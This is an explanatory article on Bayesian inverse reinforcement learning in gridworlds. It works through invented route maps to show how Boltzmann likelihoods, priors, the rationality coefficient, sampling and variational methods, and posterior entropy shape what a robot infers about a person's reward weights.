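# Posteriors over reward weights in gridworld inverse reinforcement learning, and entropy as a measure of the learner's confidence

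## Inferring a reward function from behaviour in a grid

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and a machine searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and estimates the reward function. This is useful because rewards written by hand tend to leave something out, and a machine that optimises them may do things its programmer never wanted. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. Much of the testing takes place in gridworlds, small simulated maps of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time.

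### The grid as a decision problem

A gridworld is a simple Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of acting step by step. An MDP consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

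*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses four gridworld maps, each 20 by 20 cells. The state is the cell the agent occupies. The agent starts in the upper-left corner and can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, but a step off the edge leaves it where it was. Each cell has a lava value between 0 and 1, and the lower-right cell is the goal. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 35 steps, which is the horizon.

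Transitions in those maps are deterministic, so a step to the right always lands one cell to the right. Transitions can also be random. In an exercise from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a drone crosses a 20-by-20 grid through a storm. Near the storm's centre, the wind will probably override the chosen move and push the drone in a random direction, so the transition function has to give probabilities. The drone has 100 steps before its fuel runs out. Other formulations have no horizon and instead shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step.

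### Reward as a list of weights

A fully general reward function for a 20-by-20 map would give each of the 400 cells its own number. Researchers usually assume something much smaller. They describe each cell by a few features and give each feature a weight, and the reward of a path is the weighted sum of the features along it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017), for instance, the features stand for kinds of terrain such as swamp or forest, and every step adds a fixed amount on top. With lava and steps as the only features, the reward of a path ξ is

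$$r_\theta(\xi) = w_{\text{lava}} \cdot (\text{lava cells crossed}) + w_{\text{step}} \cdot (\text{steps taken}),$$

where θ = (w_lava, w_step) is the vector of reward weights. A negative weight makes a feature a cost, a positive weight makes it a benefit, and zero means that the person does not care.

An invented map makes this concrete. It has three rows and five columns, and moves go up, down, left or right. The start is at the left end of the top row and the goal is at the right end of the same row. Two of the three cells between them are lava, one of them in the centre column, and the centre cell of the middle row is lava too. A person can take one of three routes:

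- the direct route along the top row, with 4 steps and 2 lava cells;
- the middle route, one row down and back up, with 6 steps and 1 lava cell;
- the long route along the bottom row, with 8 steps and no lava.

Suppose the lava weight is either 0 or −4 and the step weight is either −1 or +1. That makes four reward hypotheses, and the formula gives each route a score under each one.

| Hypothesis | w_lava | w_step | Direct route | Middle route | Long route |
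|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0 | −1 | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Lava-averse | −4 | −1 | −12 | −10 | −8 |
| Stroller | 0 | +1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Lava-averse stroller | −4 | +1 | −4 | 2 | 8 |

The table has no column for reaching the goal, because all three routes reach it and any bonus for doing so would raise every score in a row by the same amount. This is also why "the inferred goal" in this field means a vector of weights rather than a destination. Freedman and colleagues gave the goal cell a weight of 2.0 under every hypothesis, so their robot had to learn only the penalties for lava and for each extra step. They point out that the robot treats the goal cell as just one feature among several. The mathematics doesn't require the path to end there, though people who hear the word "goal" tend to assume that it must.

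Reward weights, unlike a memorised path, also carry over to new maps. Gammelli and colleagues compare two robots that learn from an expert's routes how to drive across a city. One copies the expert's turns and gets stuck at the first intersection the expert never visited. The other learns that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, so it can plan a route through streets the expert never drove.

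### Why one path fits many rewards

If the person demonstrates the long route and chooses well, the table rules out the hurried hypothesis, since someone who only wanted to save steps would have walked straight through the lava. The long route is best under each of the other three hypotheses, so the detour may show a dislike of lava, a liking for long walks, or both.

Under both the lava-averse and stroller hypotheses, the long route scores 2 points more than the middle one and 4 points more than the direct one. If the person's choices depend only on these differences, watching more walks across this map would not help a robot tell which hypothesis is true. A map without lava would distinguish them, because the lava-averse person would take the shortest route and the stroller the longest.

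Brown and Niekum give a similar case in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their demonstrator walks around a shaded region of a small grid. That path implies that neither of the two features has a positive weight and that the shaded feature's weight is no higher than the other's. Equal weights would also fit the path, so the robot cannot conclude that the demonstrator prefers unshaded cells to shaded ones.

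The most extreme example is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every path is then equally good, so every demonstration is optimal, and a method that accepts any reward function under which the expert acted optimally can return this one. Gammelli and colleagues use it to show that the problem is ill-posed even with unlimited demonstrations from an expert with flawless judgement.

### From one answer to a distribution

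The early methods dealt with this by adding a tie-breaking rule. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the reward functions under which an observed policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) is optimal, then picked the one that separates that policy most sharply from the alternatives. Later researchers proposed other rules. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bajgar, Abate and colleagues name two as the most prominent: maximum margin, the family that includes Ng and Russell's rule, and maximum entropy, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as preferring the least committal reward that fits the demonstrations. Both return a single reward function, so the user cannot tell whether it was the only candidate or one of many.

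In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward function. In their example, an MDP with four states, the expert keeps returning to one state. The expert's action there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The reward could be in the state the expert returns to, or in either of the other two, which the expert reaches through it. They concluded that the learner should assign a probability to each candidate reward function.

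The robot computes those probabilities with Bayes' rule, using a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the distribution over reward weights before the robot has seen anything. The likelihood is the probability that a person with given weights would have produced the demonstration the robot saw. The robot multiplies the two for each set of weights and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which is the distribution after the evidence.

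In the small map, a robot with a uniform prior gives each of the four hypotheses a probability of 1/4. If the person never makes a mistake, the likelihood of the long route is 0 under the hurried hypothesis and 1 under the other three. After observing the long route, the robot therefore assigns a posterior probability of 0 to the hurried hypothesis and 1/3 to each of the others. Real people do make mistakes, so researchers normally assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means they pick better options more often but not always. Under that assumption, the hurried hypothesis becomes improbable but is not ruled out.

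Ramachandran and Amir wrote that, unlike the earlier work, their method allows the expert to err, does not require the robot to know what the expert would do in every state, and lets outside knowledge enter through the prior. If most cells probably do not matter, for example, the prior can put most of its probability near zero. They also proved that the older method is a special case of theirs. When the expert is optimal and the robot knows the full policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the highest point of the posterior under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. That point is not always a good one to report, because these posteriors often have several peaks and most of the probability may lie away from the tallest.

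A robot that has to act still needs a single plan. The policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward under the posterior. In the small map, averaging the three surviving hypotheses gives a lava weight of about −2.7 and a step weight of about +0.3. On a map without lava, a robot using these weights will take a longer route than it needs to, even though there is a one-in-three chance that the person dislikes every step. This is the best choice in expectation, given what the robot knows, but only the full posterior shows that the hypotheses disagree about whether walking is good or bad.

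In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Chan and van der Schaar make a related argument for keeping the full posterior over rewards. Its spread shows which parts of the state space the demonstrations do not cover, so it can guide further data collection. In medicine, where a bad action may hurt someone, they argue that a learner needs some confidence in the reward before acting on it. The usual measure of that confidence is the posterior's entropy, which measures its spread.

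### Why researchers use grids

The main advantage of a small enough problem is that the posterior can be computed exactly. The hard part of Bayes' rule is computing the normalising constant, which is the total of prior times likelihood over every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir call this constant hard to compute and avoid it by using a random walk to draw samples from the posterior. With a finite list of weight vectors, the total is an ordinary sum. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) fixes a set of values that each weight can take, computes the unnormalised posterior at every combination, and divides by the total.

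Planning in a grid also takes little computation. To score a hypothesis under most models of the person, the robot has to solve the MDP again to work out how someone with those weights would behave. One of Gammelli and colleagues' exercises shows how much a grid helps. On a map with three segments to a side, where every move goes towards the far corner, there are 20 routes, but dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end one junction at a time, needs only 15 evaluations. With 20 segments to a side, there are about 138 billion routes, and dynamic programming needs 440 evaluations.

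An exact posterior depends on the list of hypotheses being finite, and a small map does not guarantee that. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) used a grid of only 6 by 6 cells, but the rewards for mud, water and lava could each be any number from −100 to 0, which gives infinitely many hypotheses. Chan and van der Schaar call exact Bayesian inference over the reward intractable even in the simplest setting. That is true of continuous weights, but a posterior over a table of four hypotheses can be computed exactly. Even finite lists grow quickly, since five possible values for each of three weights make 125 vectors, and five for each of ten weights make almost ten million. A coarser list takes less computation but can represent fewer ratios between rewards. It can represent "water is 10 times worse than grass" only if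 it contains two values in that ratio.

### What the grids leave out

A gridworld leaves out most of what makes the problem hard outside a simulator. The robot in a grid usually knows the map, the effect of every move and the type of every cell. Physical robots face friction and contact forces that are hard to model, and they often cannot observe the full state. The size of the state space is another obstacle. If n quantities describe the state and each can take M values, dynamic programming has to handle Mⁿ states at every stage. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states, even without counting velocities.

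The robot is also given the features, since someone has decided in advance that lava and steps are what matter. Brown and colleagues observed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) that researchers had used Bayesian IRL only on low-dimensional problems, often with a few hand-crafted features, and set out to find a faster method. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues describe their grids as a stepping stone towards continuous and more realistic settings.

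The people are usually simulated as well. Freedman and colleagues' demonstrator is a program that picks the best available path under the true weights, and the robot's prior includes those weights by construction. Experimenters need this setup because they can't score the robot without a known right answer. A real person may care about something that none of the grid's features represent, such as the view from the bottom row. Every hypothesis is then wrong, but the posterior probabilities still add up to 1.

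## How a demonstration becomes a posterior over reward weights

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood shifts probability between hypotheses. People don't always take the best path, so the robot needs a rule for how often they take a worse one and how much worse it is likely to be.

### The Boltzmann likelihood

Most researchers use the same rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it for any situation in which a person picks one option c from a choice set. When the person gives a demonstration, the options are the paths they could have walked, and the probability that they pick path c is

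$$P(c \mid \theta, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}.$$

The exponential gives every path a positive score, even when all the rewards are negative. The rationality coefficient β sets how steeply the score rises with reward. Dividing each score by the total for all paths in the choice set turns the scores into probabilities. For any two paths, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × the difference in reward), so with β = 1, a path one point better is 2.7 times as likely, and a path two points better is 7.4 times as likely.

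The robot then multiplies by the prior and normalises:

$$P(\theta \mid c, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta, \mathcal{C})\, P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(c \mid \theta', \mathcal{C})\, P(\theta')}.$$

For each hypothesis, the robot sums over paths to compute the likelihood, and then it sums once over all the hypotheses to apply Bayes' rule. If the person gives a second demonstration, the posterior from the first becomes the new prior. The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the final posterior, because the robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods.

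Ramachandran and Amir chose an exponential because it makes better actions more likely and "is easy to reason with". Jeon and colleagues derive it by imagining a person who is content, on average, with a reward that falls short of the best by ε. Many patterns of choice would have that average, and the Boltzmann rule is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the average itself. A larger ε gives a smaller β. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula by requiring the predicted paths to have the same average features as the demonstrated ones, then again taking the distribution with the highest entropy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a more psychological picture, in which each option has a definite utility that the person perceives with some distortion.

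None of this is evidence that people choose this way. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) treats the mismatch between the formula and human behaviour as a bottleneck for robots that work alongside people.

### Three routes and four hypotheses

On the three-row map, the middle route was nobody's favourite. A second invented map, on which each route is the best choice for someone, shows more of how the formula behaves. Here the agent can also move diagonally, and walls leave three routes to the goal:

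- S, the short route, with 2 lava cells and 4 steps;
- M, the middle route, with 1 lava cell and 5 steps;
- L, the long route, with no lava and 8 steps.

The robot considers four hypotheses. Each step subtracts 1 point under all of them, and they differ only in the lava weight, which is −4 under A, −2 under B, 0 under C and +1 under D. Hypothesis D describes someone who enjoys lava. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/4, and β is 1.

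| Hypothesis | Lava and step weights | Reward of S | Reward of M | Reward of L | P(S) | P(M) | P(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4, −1 | −12 | −9 | −8 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 |
| B | −2, −1 | −8 | −7 | −8 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| C | 0, −1 | −4 | −5 | −8 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| D | +1, −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

In row A, the scores relative to the best route, L, are exp(−4) = 0.018 for S, exp(−1) = 0.368 for M and 1 for L. They add up to 1.386, so L has a probability of 1/1.386, or 0.721.

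Each row's probabilities add up to 1, apart from rounding, because the person has to take some route. After seeing a demonstration, the robot uses the column for that route, which need not add up to 1. If the person walks M, the equal priors cancel, and the robot divides each of the four numbers under P(M) by their total, 1.226.

| Demonstrations | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
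| S | 0.007 | 0.116 | 0.395 | 0.481 |
| M | 0.216 | 0.470 | 0.216 | 0.097 |
| L | 0.760 | 0.223 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| M twice | 0.145 | 0.682 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| M, then L | 0.603 | 0.385 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

A single walk along M makes B the most probable hypothesis but leaves A and C tied, because the person loses one point by not taking L under A, and the same by not taking S under C. A walk along L is much more informative, since it would lose the person four or six points under C or D.

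A robot that assumes the person always takes the best route could not compute a posterior for the last row. M is the best route only under B, and L is the best only under A, so every hypothesis gives the two walks together a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would have to divide zero by zero. With β = 1, the robot considers A most likely and B only a little less likely.

### What the sum over paths does

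The denominator of the likelihood accounts for the routes the person passed up, and without it the robot would draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the person walks M and the robot compares only the numerators, exp(−9), exp(−7), exp(−5) and exp(−4). After rescaling, D gets 0.702, C gets 0.258, and B gets 0.035. The robot concludes that the person probably enjoys lava, because M's reward is highest under D. But under D the person could have had −2 by taking S, and would usually have done so.

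In the original paper on Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir give each observed move its own normalising constant, then fold these into a single constant that their algorithm can ignore. This is loose, because each move's constant is a sum over the available actions, and that sum changes with the reward function. Later papers, such as Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the constants out.

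The sum covers only the options the person was choosing between. If someone shows the person only M and L and asks which is better, the choice set has two members. Picking M then leaves A at 0.092, B at 0.249, C at 0.325 and D at 0.335. The person has rejected the long detour but not S, which wasn't offered, so the answer counts against A and barely separates B, C and D. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with a gridworld that contains a rug, where fewer reward functions fit a demonstration than fit a comparison. They also extend the formula to behaviour that hardly looks like a choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off has in effect chosen a path on which the robot stops there over the path it was about to follow.

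To interpret a demonstration, the robot has to assume what else the person could have done, and a wrong assumption changes the denominator of every likelihood. A comparison avoids this because the robot and the person both know the two options.

The sum can also have an enormous number of terms. On the 20-by-20 maps that Freedman and colleagues used, with eight directions and 35 steps, there are about 4 × 10³¹ sequences of moves. Freedman and colleagues kept only paths that are optimal under at least one set of weights in the prior, a test that S, M and L would all pass. Ziebart and colleagues found a way to add up the paths without listing them. Their algorithm starts with a score of 1 at the end and works backwards. In a deterministic grid, each cell's total is its exponentiated reward times the sum of the totals of the cells the agent can reach from it in one move. This is a planner's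 backward pass with a sum in place of the maximum. Jeon and colleagues list cruder options for cases where neither method suits, such as estimating the sum from a sample of paths or approximating it from the shape of the reward near the demonstrated path.

### Scoring each move instead of the whole path

Many papers on Bayesian IRL, including the first, apply the Boltzmann rule to single moves. For this they need the optimal Q-value, Q\*(s, a), which is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of a move is

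$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a'))},$$

and the likelihood of a demonstration is the product over its moves. Ramachandran and Amir justify the multiplication by assuming that the person follows a fixed policy, so that what they do in a cell does not depend on how they got there. Chance events, such as a gust of wind, drop out. As Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, show, the transition probabilities are the same under every reward function and cancel in the posterior.

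The two versions of the rule give different answers, and the difference depends on where the paths fork. Suppose that on the three-route map L branches off at the start, S and M share a corridor and split later, and the person cannot turn back. Under B, the branch to L has a Q-value of −8 at the start, and the corridor has −7 because the person can still take M. The person therefore takes L with probability 0.269. In the corridor they choose M over S with probability 0.731, so the overall probability is 0.534 for M and 0.197 for S. The path-level rule gave S and L 0.212 each, because they are worth the same under B.

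The effect on the posterior is small here. After a walk along M, the four hypotheses have probabilities of 0.218, 0.455, 0.225 and 0.101, so B is still the most probable, but A and C are no longer equally probable.

Ziebart and colleagues regard this dependence on forks as a defect, known as label bias. In their example, three equally good roads lead from one town to another, and two of them share a first stretch. The path-level rule gives each road a probability of one third, while the action-level rule gives 50% to the separate road and 25% to each of the others. Under the action-level rule, these probabilities can change on the return trip, and the best policy may not be the most probable one.

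They tested both rules on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 7,403 trips held back for the test. The most likely route under the path-level rule matched an average of 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, against 77.3% for the action-level rule. The match was at least 90% on 53.0% of trips for the path-level rule and 50.4% for the action-level rule. The differences are statistically significant but not large, which fits the toy example above.

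The action-level rule has an advantage when moves can go wrong, because it scores the action the person chose and ignores where the wind then carried them. The exact path-level distribution is generally intractable in such a world, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for taxis but less so for a drone in a storm.

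Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to any use of Q-values in the likelihood. They argue that such a likelihood can break the conditions for a rational update, one of which is that evidence with a higher likelihood should lead to a higher posterior probability, and that nobody has checked whether it does. But they write the likelihood only as proportional to exp(βQ\*), and their objection seems to be aimed at that form. Dividing exp(βQ\*) by its sum over actions gives an ordinary probability of an action, so Bayes' rule applies whether or not the formula describes people well.

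Their own method estimates the likelihood from simulations. Before inference starts, they simulate agents with known rewards and record what those agents do. They then rate a candidate reward by how often agents with similar rewards made moves similar to those in the demonstration.

### How β sharpens or flattens the evidence

The same walk along M can mean almost nothing or almost everything, depending on β.

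| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.321 | 0.247 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.470 | 0.216 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.754 | 0.114 | 0.017 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows, the demonstration approaches a set of hard constraints, which Jeon and colleagues write as inequalities requiring the chosen path to have at least as much reward as every other path in the choice set. Even with an infinite β, the robot can remain uncertain. After a walk along S, it gives C and D probability 1/2 each, because S is the best route under both.

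Doubling β also differs from watching the person twice. One walk along M with β = 2 gives B a posterior probability of 0.754, while two walks with β = 1 give it 0.682. The results differ because the likelihoods have the same numerators but different denominators.

A value of β for paths does not carry over to single moves, either. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* notes that β interpolates between random and optimal behaviour differently in the two versions. On the forked map with β = 0, the path-level rule gives each route a probability of one third. Under the action-level rule, the person is equally likely to choose either branch at each fork, so they take L half the time.

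The programmer usually picks the value of β. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and a program infers a reward function from their answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. The paper proposes varying β instead, so that judgements likely to be distorted by bias count for less.

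A poor choice of β makes the inferred reward less accurate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that wrongly assumes a person's demonstrations are rational and infers the reward badly. A second robot has learned how unreliable that person's demonstrations are, so it asks for comparisons instead, which are often easier to get right.

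The robot can infer β along with the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give β a gamma prior, which covers all positive numbers, and sample β and the reward together. For a simpler version on the three-route map, suppose β is either 0.5 or 2, with equal prior probability. The probability that β = 2 rises to 0.56 if the person walks M twice, but falls to 0.34 if they walk M and then L, since a careful person would be less likely to switch.

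This works only because something other than the choices fixes the scale of the rewards. If the robot halves every weight and doubles β, all the likelihoods stay the same, so it cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. On the three-route map, the step weight of −1 fixes the scale.

### What the prior contributes

With equal priors, the posterior depends only on the likelihoods. If the robot has instead met many people who walk straight through lava, it might give C a prior of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. After one walk along M, C then has a posterior probability of 0.659 and B only 0.204.

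The prior makes C seven times as likely as B. Each walk along M is 2.17 times as likely under B as under C, so it multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.17. B needs a factor of more than seven to overtake C. Two walks give 4.7 and three give 10.2, so B takes the lead at the third walk, with a posterior probability of 0.558 against 0.382 for C. A strong prior against B delays this result but doesn't prevent it, unless B's prior probability is exactly zero, in which case no number of demonstrations can raise it.

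When every cell has its own reward, the prior has to cover hundreds of rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior to suit the type of problem. For a planning task with a few goals, they recommend a Beta distribution, which puts most of its probability near the highest and lowest possible rewards. For adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure, they use the Ising model from physics, which lets neighbouring states have related rewards.

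Choi and Kim found that a good prior reliably brought the learner's estimated weights closer to the truth, but did not always lead to better behaviour. They divided gridworlds into square regions, drew a weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution, and gave the learner ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. On a 24-by-24 grid with 36 regions, the posterior mean lay 3.27 from the true weights under a uniform prior and 0.86 under the Gaussian prior used to generate them. But the plan computed from the Gaussian-prior weights lost more reward, 2.21 against 1.38 for the uniform prior. With 144 regions, the Gaussian prior reduced both the error in the weights and the lost reward.

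### Sampling from a posterior that is too large to list

If each cell has its own continuous reward, the normalising sum becomes an integral over hundreds of dimensions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid computing this integral by taking a random walk over reward functions. The walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the reward functions it visits form a sample from the posterior.

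PolicyWalk, the algorithm of Ramachandran and Amir, works on a lattice of reward vectors, where neighbours differ by a small fixed amount. It goes as follows:

1. Start at a random reward vector and compute the optimal policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the new rewards. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy recommends, update the policy.
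4. Move to the new vector with a probability equal to its posterior divided by that of the old vector, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Then return to step 2.

The normalising constant, which is hard to compute, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels. On the three-route map, after a demonstration along M, a proposal to move from B to A has a ratio of 0.265/0.576, so the random walk accepts it 46% of the time. It always accepts the reverse move. If the four hypotheses form a ring, so that each has two neighbours, the random walk will spend about 47% of its time at B.

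The algorithm gets its name from the way step 3 reduces computation. For a fixed policy, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so they take little computation. The robot has to plan again only when the policy changes, and the new policy is usually close to the old one, so a few rounds of improvement are enough.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the walk settles in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by the number of states. They considered the limit on rewards harmless because the user can rescale the rewards afterwards. But β multiplies the rewards, so with β fixed, rewards this small make the likelihood nearly the same for every hypothesis. The proof therefore covers only posteriors that are still close to the prior.

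In practice, the replanning becomes expensive. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids it by walking over Q-values instead of rewards. Getting from rewards to Q-values means solving the whole planning problem. The other direction takes one line, a rearranged Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is the factor by which each step shrinks later rewards. If a move has a Q-value of −6, the best move from the next cell has a Q-value of −5, and γ is 1, then the reward for the first move is −1. At each sampling step, ValueWalk proposes a table of Q-values, uses it directly in the likelihood, converts it to rewards, and evaluates the prior at those rewards. A correction factor accounts for the change from Q-values to rewards, although Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving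 it out made little difference.

Because all of this is simple arithmetic, the program can also compute the gradient, the direction in which the posterior rises fastest. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient to propose distant points that are still probable, whereas a random jump is likely to be rejected unless it is short. Bajgar and colleagues gave PolicyWalk the same improvement, which shows how much of the gain comes from better jumps and how much from not replanning. The figures are the seconds of computing needed for the equivalent of one independent sample.

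| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246.4 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, better jumps made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. The posteriors from the original PolicyWalk and ValueWalk showed no statistically significant difference on the smallest grid.

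That smallest grid also shows what a posterior over individual cell rewards looks like. The top centre cell had a reward of −30, the top right cell ended the episode with +10, and every other cell had −1. After 50 demonstrated steps, most of the posteriors concentrated around the true values. The exception was the top right cell, whose reward could have been positive or mildly negative, because the demonstrator might have gone there for a positive reward or just to avoid further step penalties. In the samples, a negative reward for that cell occurred only together with negative rewards elsewhere. Separate histograms for the nine cells would not show this relationship.

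ValueWalk suits problems in which every state-action pair has its own reward. When two weights determine all the rewards, most tables of Q-values don't correspond to any pair of weights, so the walk would have to use different coordinates. Bajgar and colleagues make a similar adjustment when rewards depend only on the state, by sampling one value per state instead of one per action.

### Fitting a simpler distribution

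A robot that needs only one estimate of the reward can search for the posterior's peak instead of sampling. Choi and Kim do this with a gradient method, and they argue that the peak is a better estimate than the mean. Their example is a row of five cells with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. The demonstrator heads right from every cell, and the prior is centred on the true rewards. Even so, the optimal policy for the posterior mean stays in the leftmost cell, while the optimal policy for the peak heads right from there, as the demonstrator did.

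Choi and Kim's example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the mean reward gives the plan with the lowest expected loss. The proof averages over everyone who might have produced the data, including people who prefer the left end and made mistakes, while the example concerns one person who made no mistakes. But the posterior's peak alone doesn't show how uncertain the robot should be.

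Variational inference keeps an estimate of the uncertainty at a much lower cost than sampling. The programmer chooses a family of simple distributions, and an optimiser searches for the member that comes closest to the posterior. If the lava weight on the three-route map could be any number, a Gaussian approximation would have just two settings, a mean and a standard deviation. The optimiser adjusts them to minimise

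$$-\log P(\text{demonstrations}) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}),$$

where q is the approximation and the KL divergence measures how far it departs from the prior. The first term favours weights that explain the demonstrations. The second penalises q for being narrower than the prior or centred elsewhere, so q moves only as far as the demonstrations justify.

Chan and van der Schaar were the first to use the method for Bayesian IRL. They trained one neural network to give a mean and variance for the reward in any state and another to estimate the Q-values, penalizing violations of the Bellman equation that links the two. The second network gives only a point estimate of each Q-value. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead fit a Gaussian to the Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derive the distribution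 over rewards from it.

The correlations are necessary because the demonstrations reveal only differences between the Q-values in a state, so all of those values could shift up or down together. The Bellman equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues replace it with the nearest Gaussian, two actions at a time. They also approximate the average of the Boltzmann rule over uncertain Q-values, because that average has no known exact formula.

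In return, the method can learn from raw pixels, which they report as a first for Bayesian IRL. They apply it to two Atari games as well as to gridworlds. The optimiser fits the distribution only where it has data, so they recommend adding paths from other sources to cover places the demonstrator never went. The time saved can be large. On three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while Chan and van der Schaar's variational method took 1 to 5 minutes. However, a distribution fitted quickly can be too wide or too narrow.

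## What the entropy of the posterior measures

A posterior over four hypotheses is easy to read from a table, but with 64 or a million hypotheses, researchers usually summarise it by its entropy. For example, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, call a robot risk-seeking if it becomes confident after only a few demonstrations. They measure its confidence by the Shannon entropy of its belief about the reward, where lower entropy means greater confidence.

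### Uncertainty in bits

If the robot gives hypothesis i a probability of pᵢ, the entropy of its belief is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The quantity −log₂ pᵢ is the surprise of learning that hypothesis i is true. It is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by the robot's own probabilities. On the three-route map, every hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/4, so H is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right one. After a walk along M, the sum is

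$$0.216 \times 2.21 + 0.470 \times 1.09 + 0.216 \times 2.21 + 0.097 \times 3.37 = 1.79 .$$

| Demonstrations | Entropy H (bits) | 2^H | H divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| M | 1.79 | 3.47 | 0.90 |
| S | 1.45 | 2.73 | 0.72 |
| M twice | 1.33 | 2.52 | 0.67 |
| M and L | 1.05 | 2.07 | 0.53 |
| L | 0.89 | 1.85 | 0.44 |

Shannon introduced the formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to measure how much information a source such as English text produces. He set three requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities. When all the options are equally likely, it should grow with their number. If a choice breaks down into two stages, the total should equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second. Shannon proved that only this formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit, but he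 thought the real justification lay in what people could do with the definition.

The third requirement helps us interpret a posterior. After a walk along L, we can split the robot's uncertainty into whether the person dislikes lava at all (A or B) and, if so, how strongly. The first part accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.89 bits, because A and B together have a probability of 0.98. The other 0.77 bits are almost entirely uncertainty about whether the lava weight is −4 or −2.

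### Effective numbers and normalised entropy

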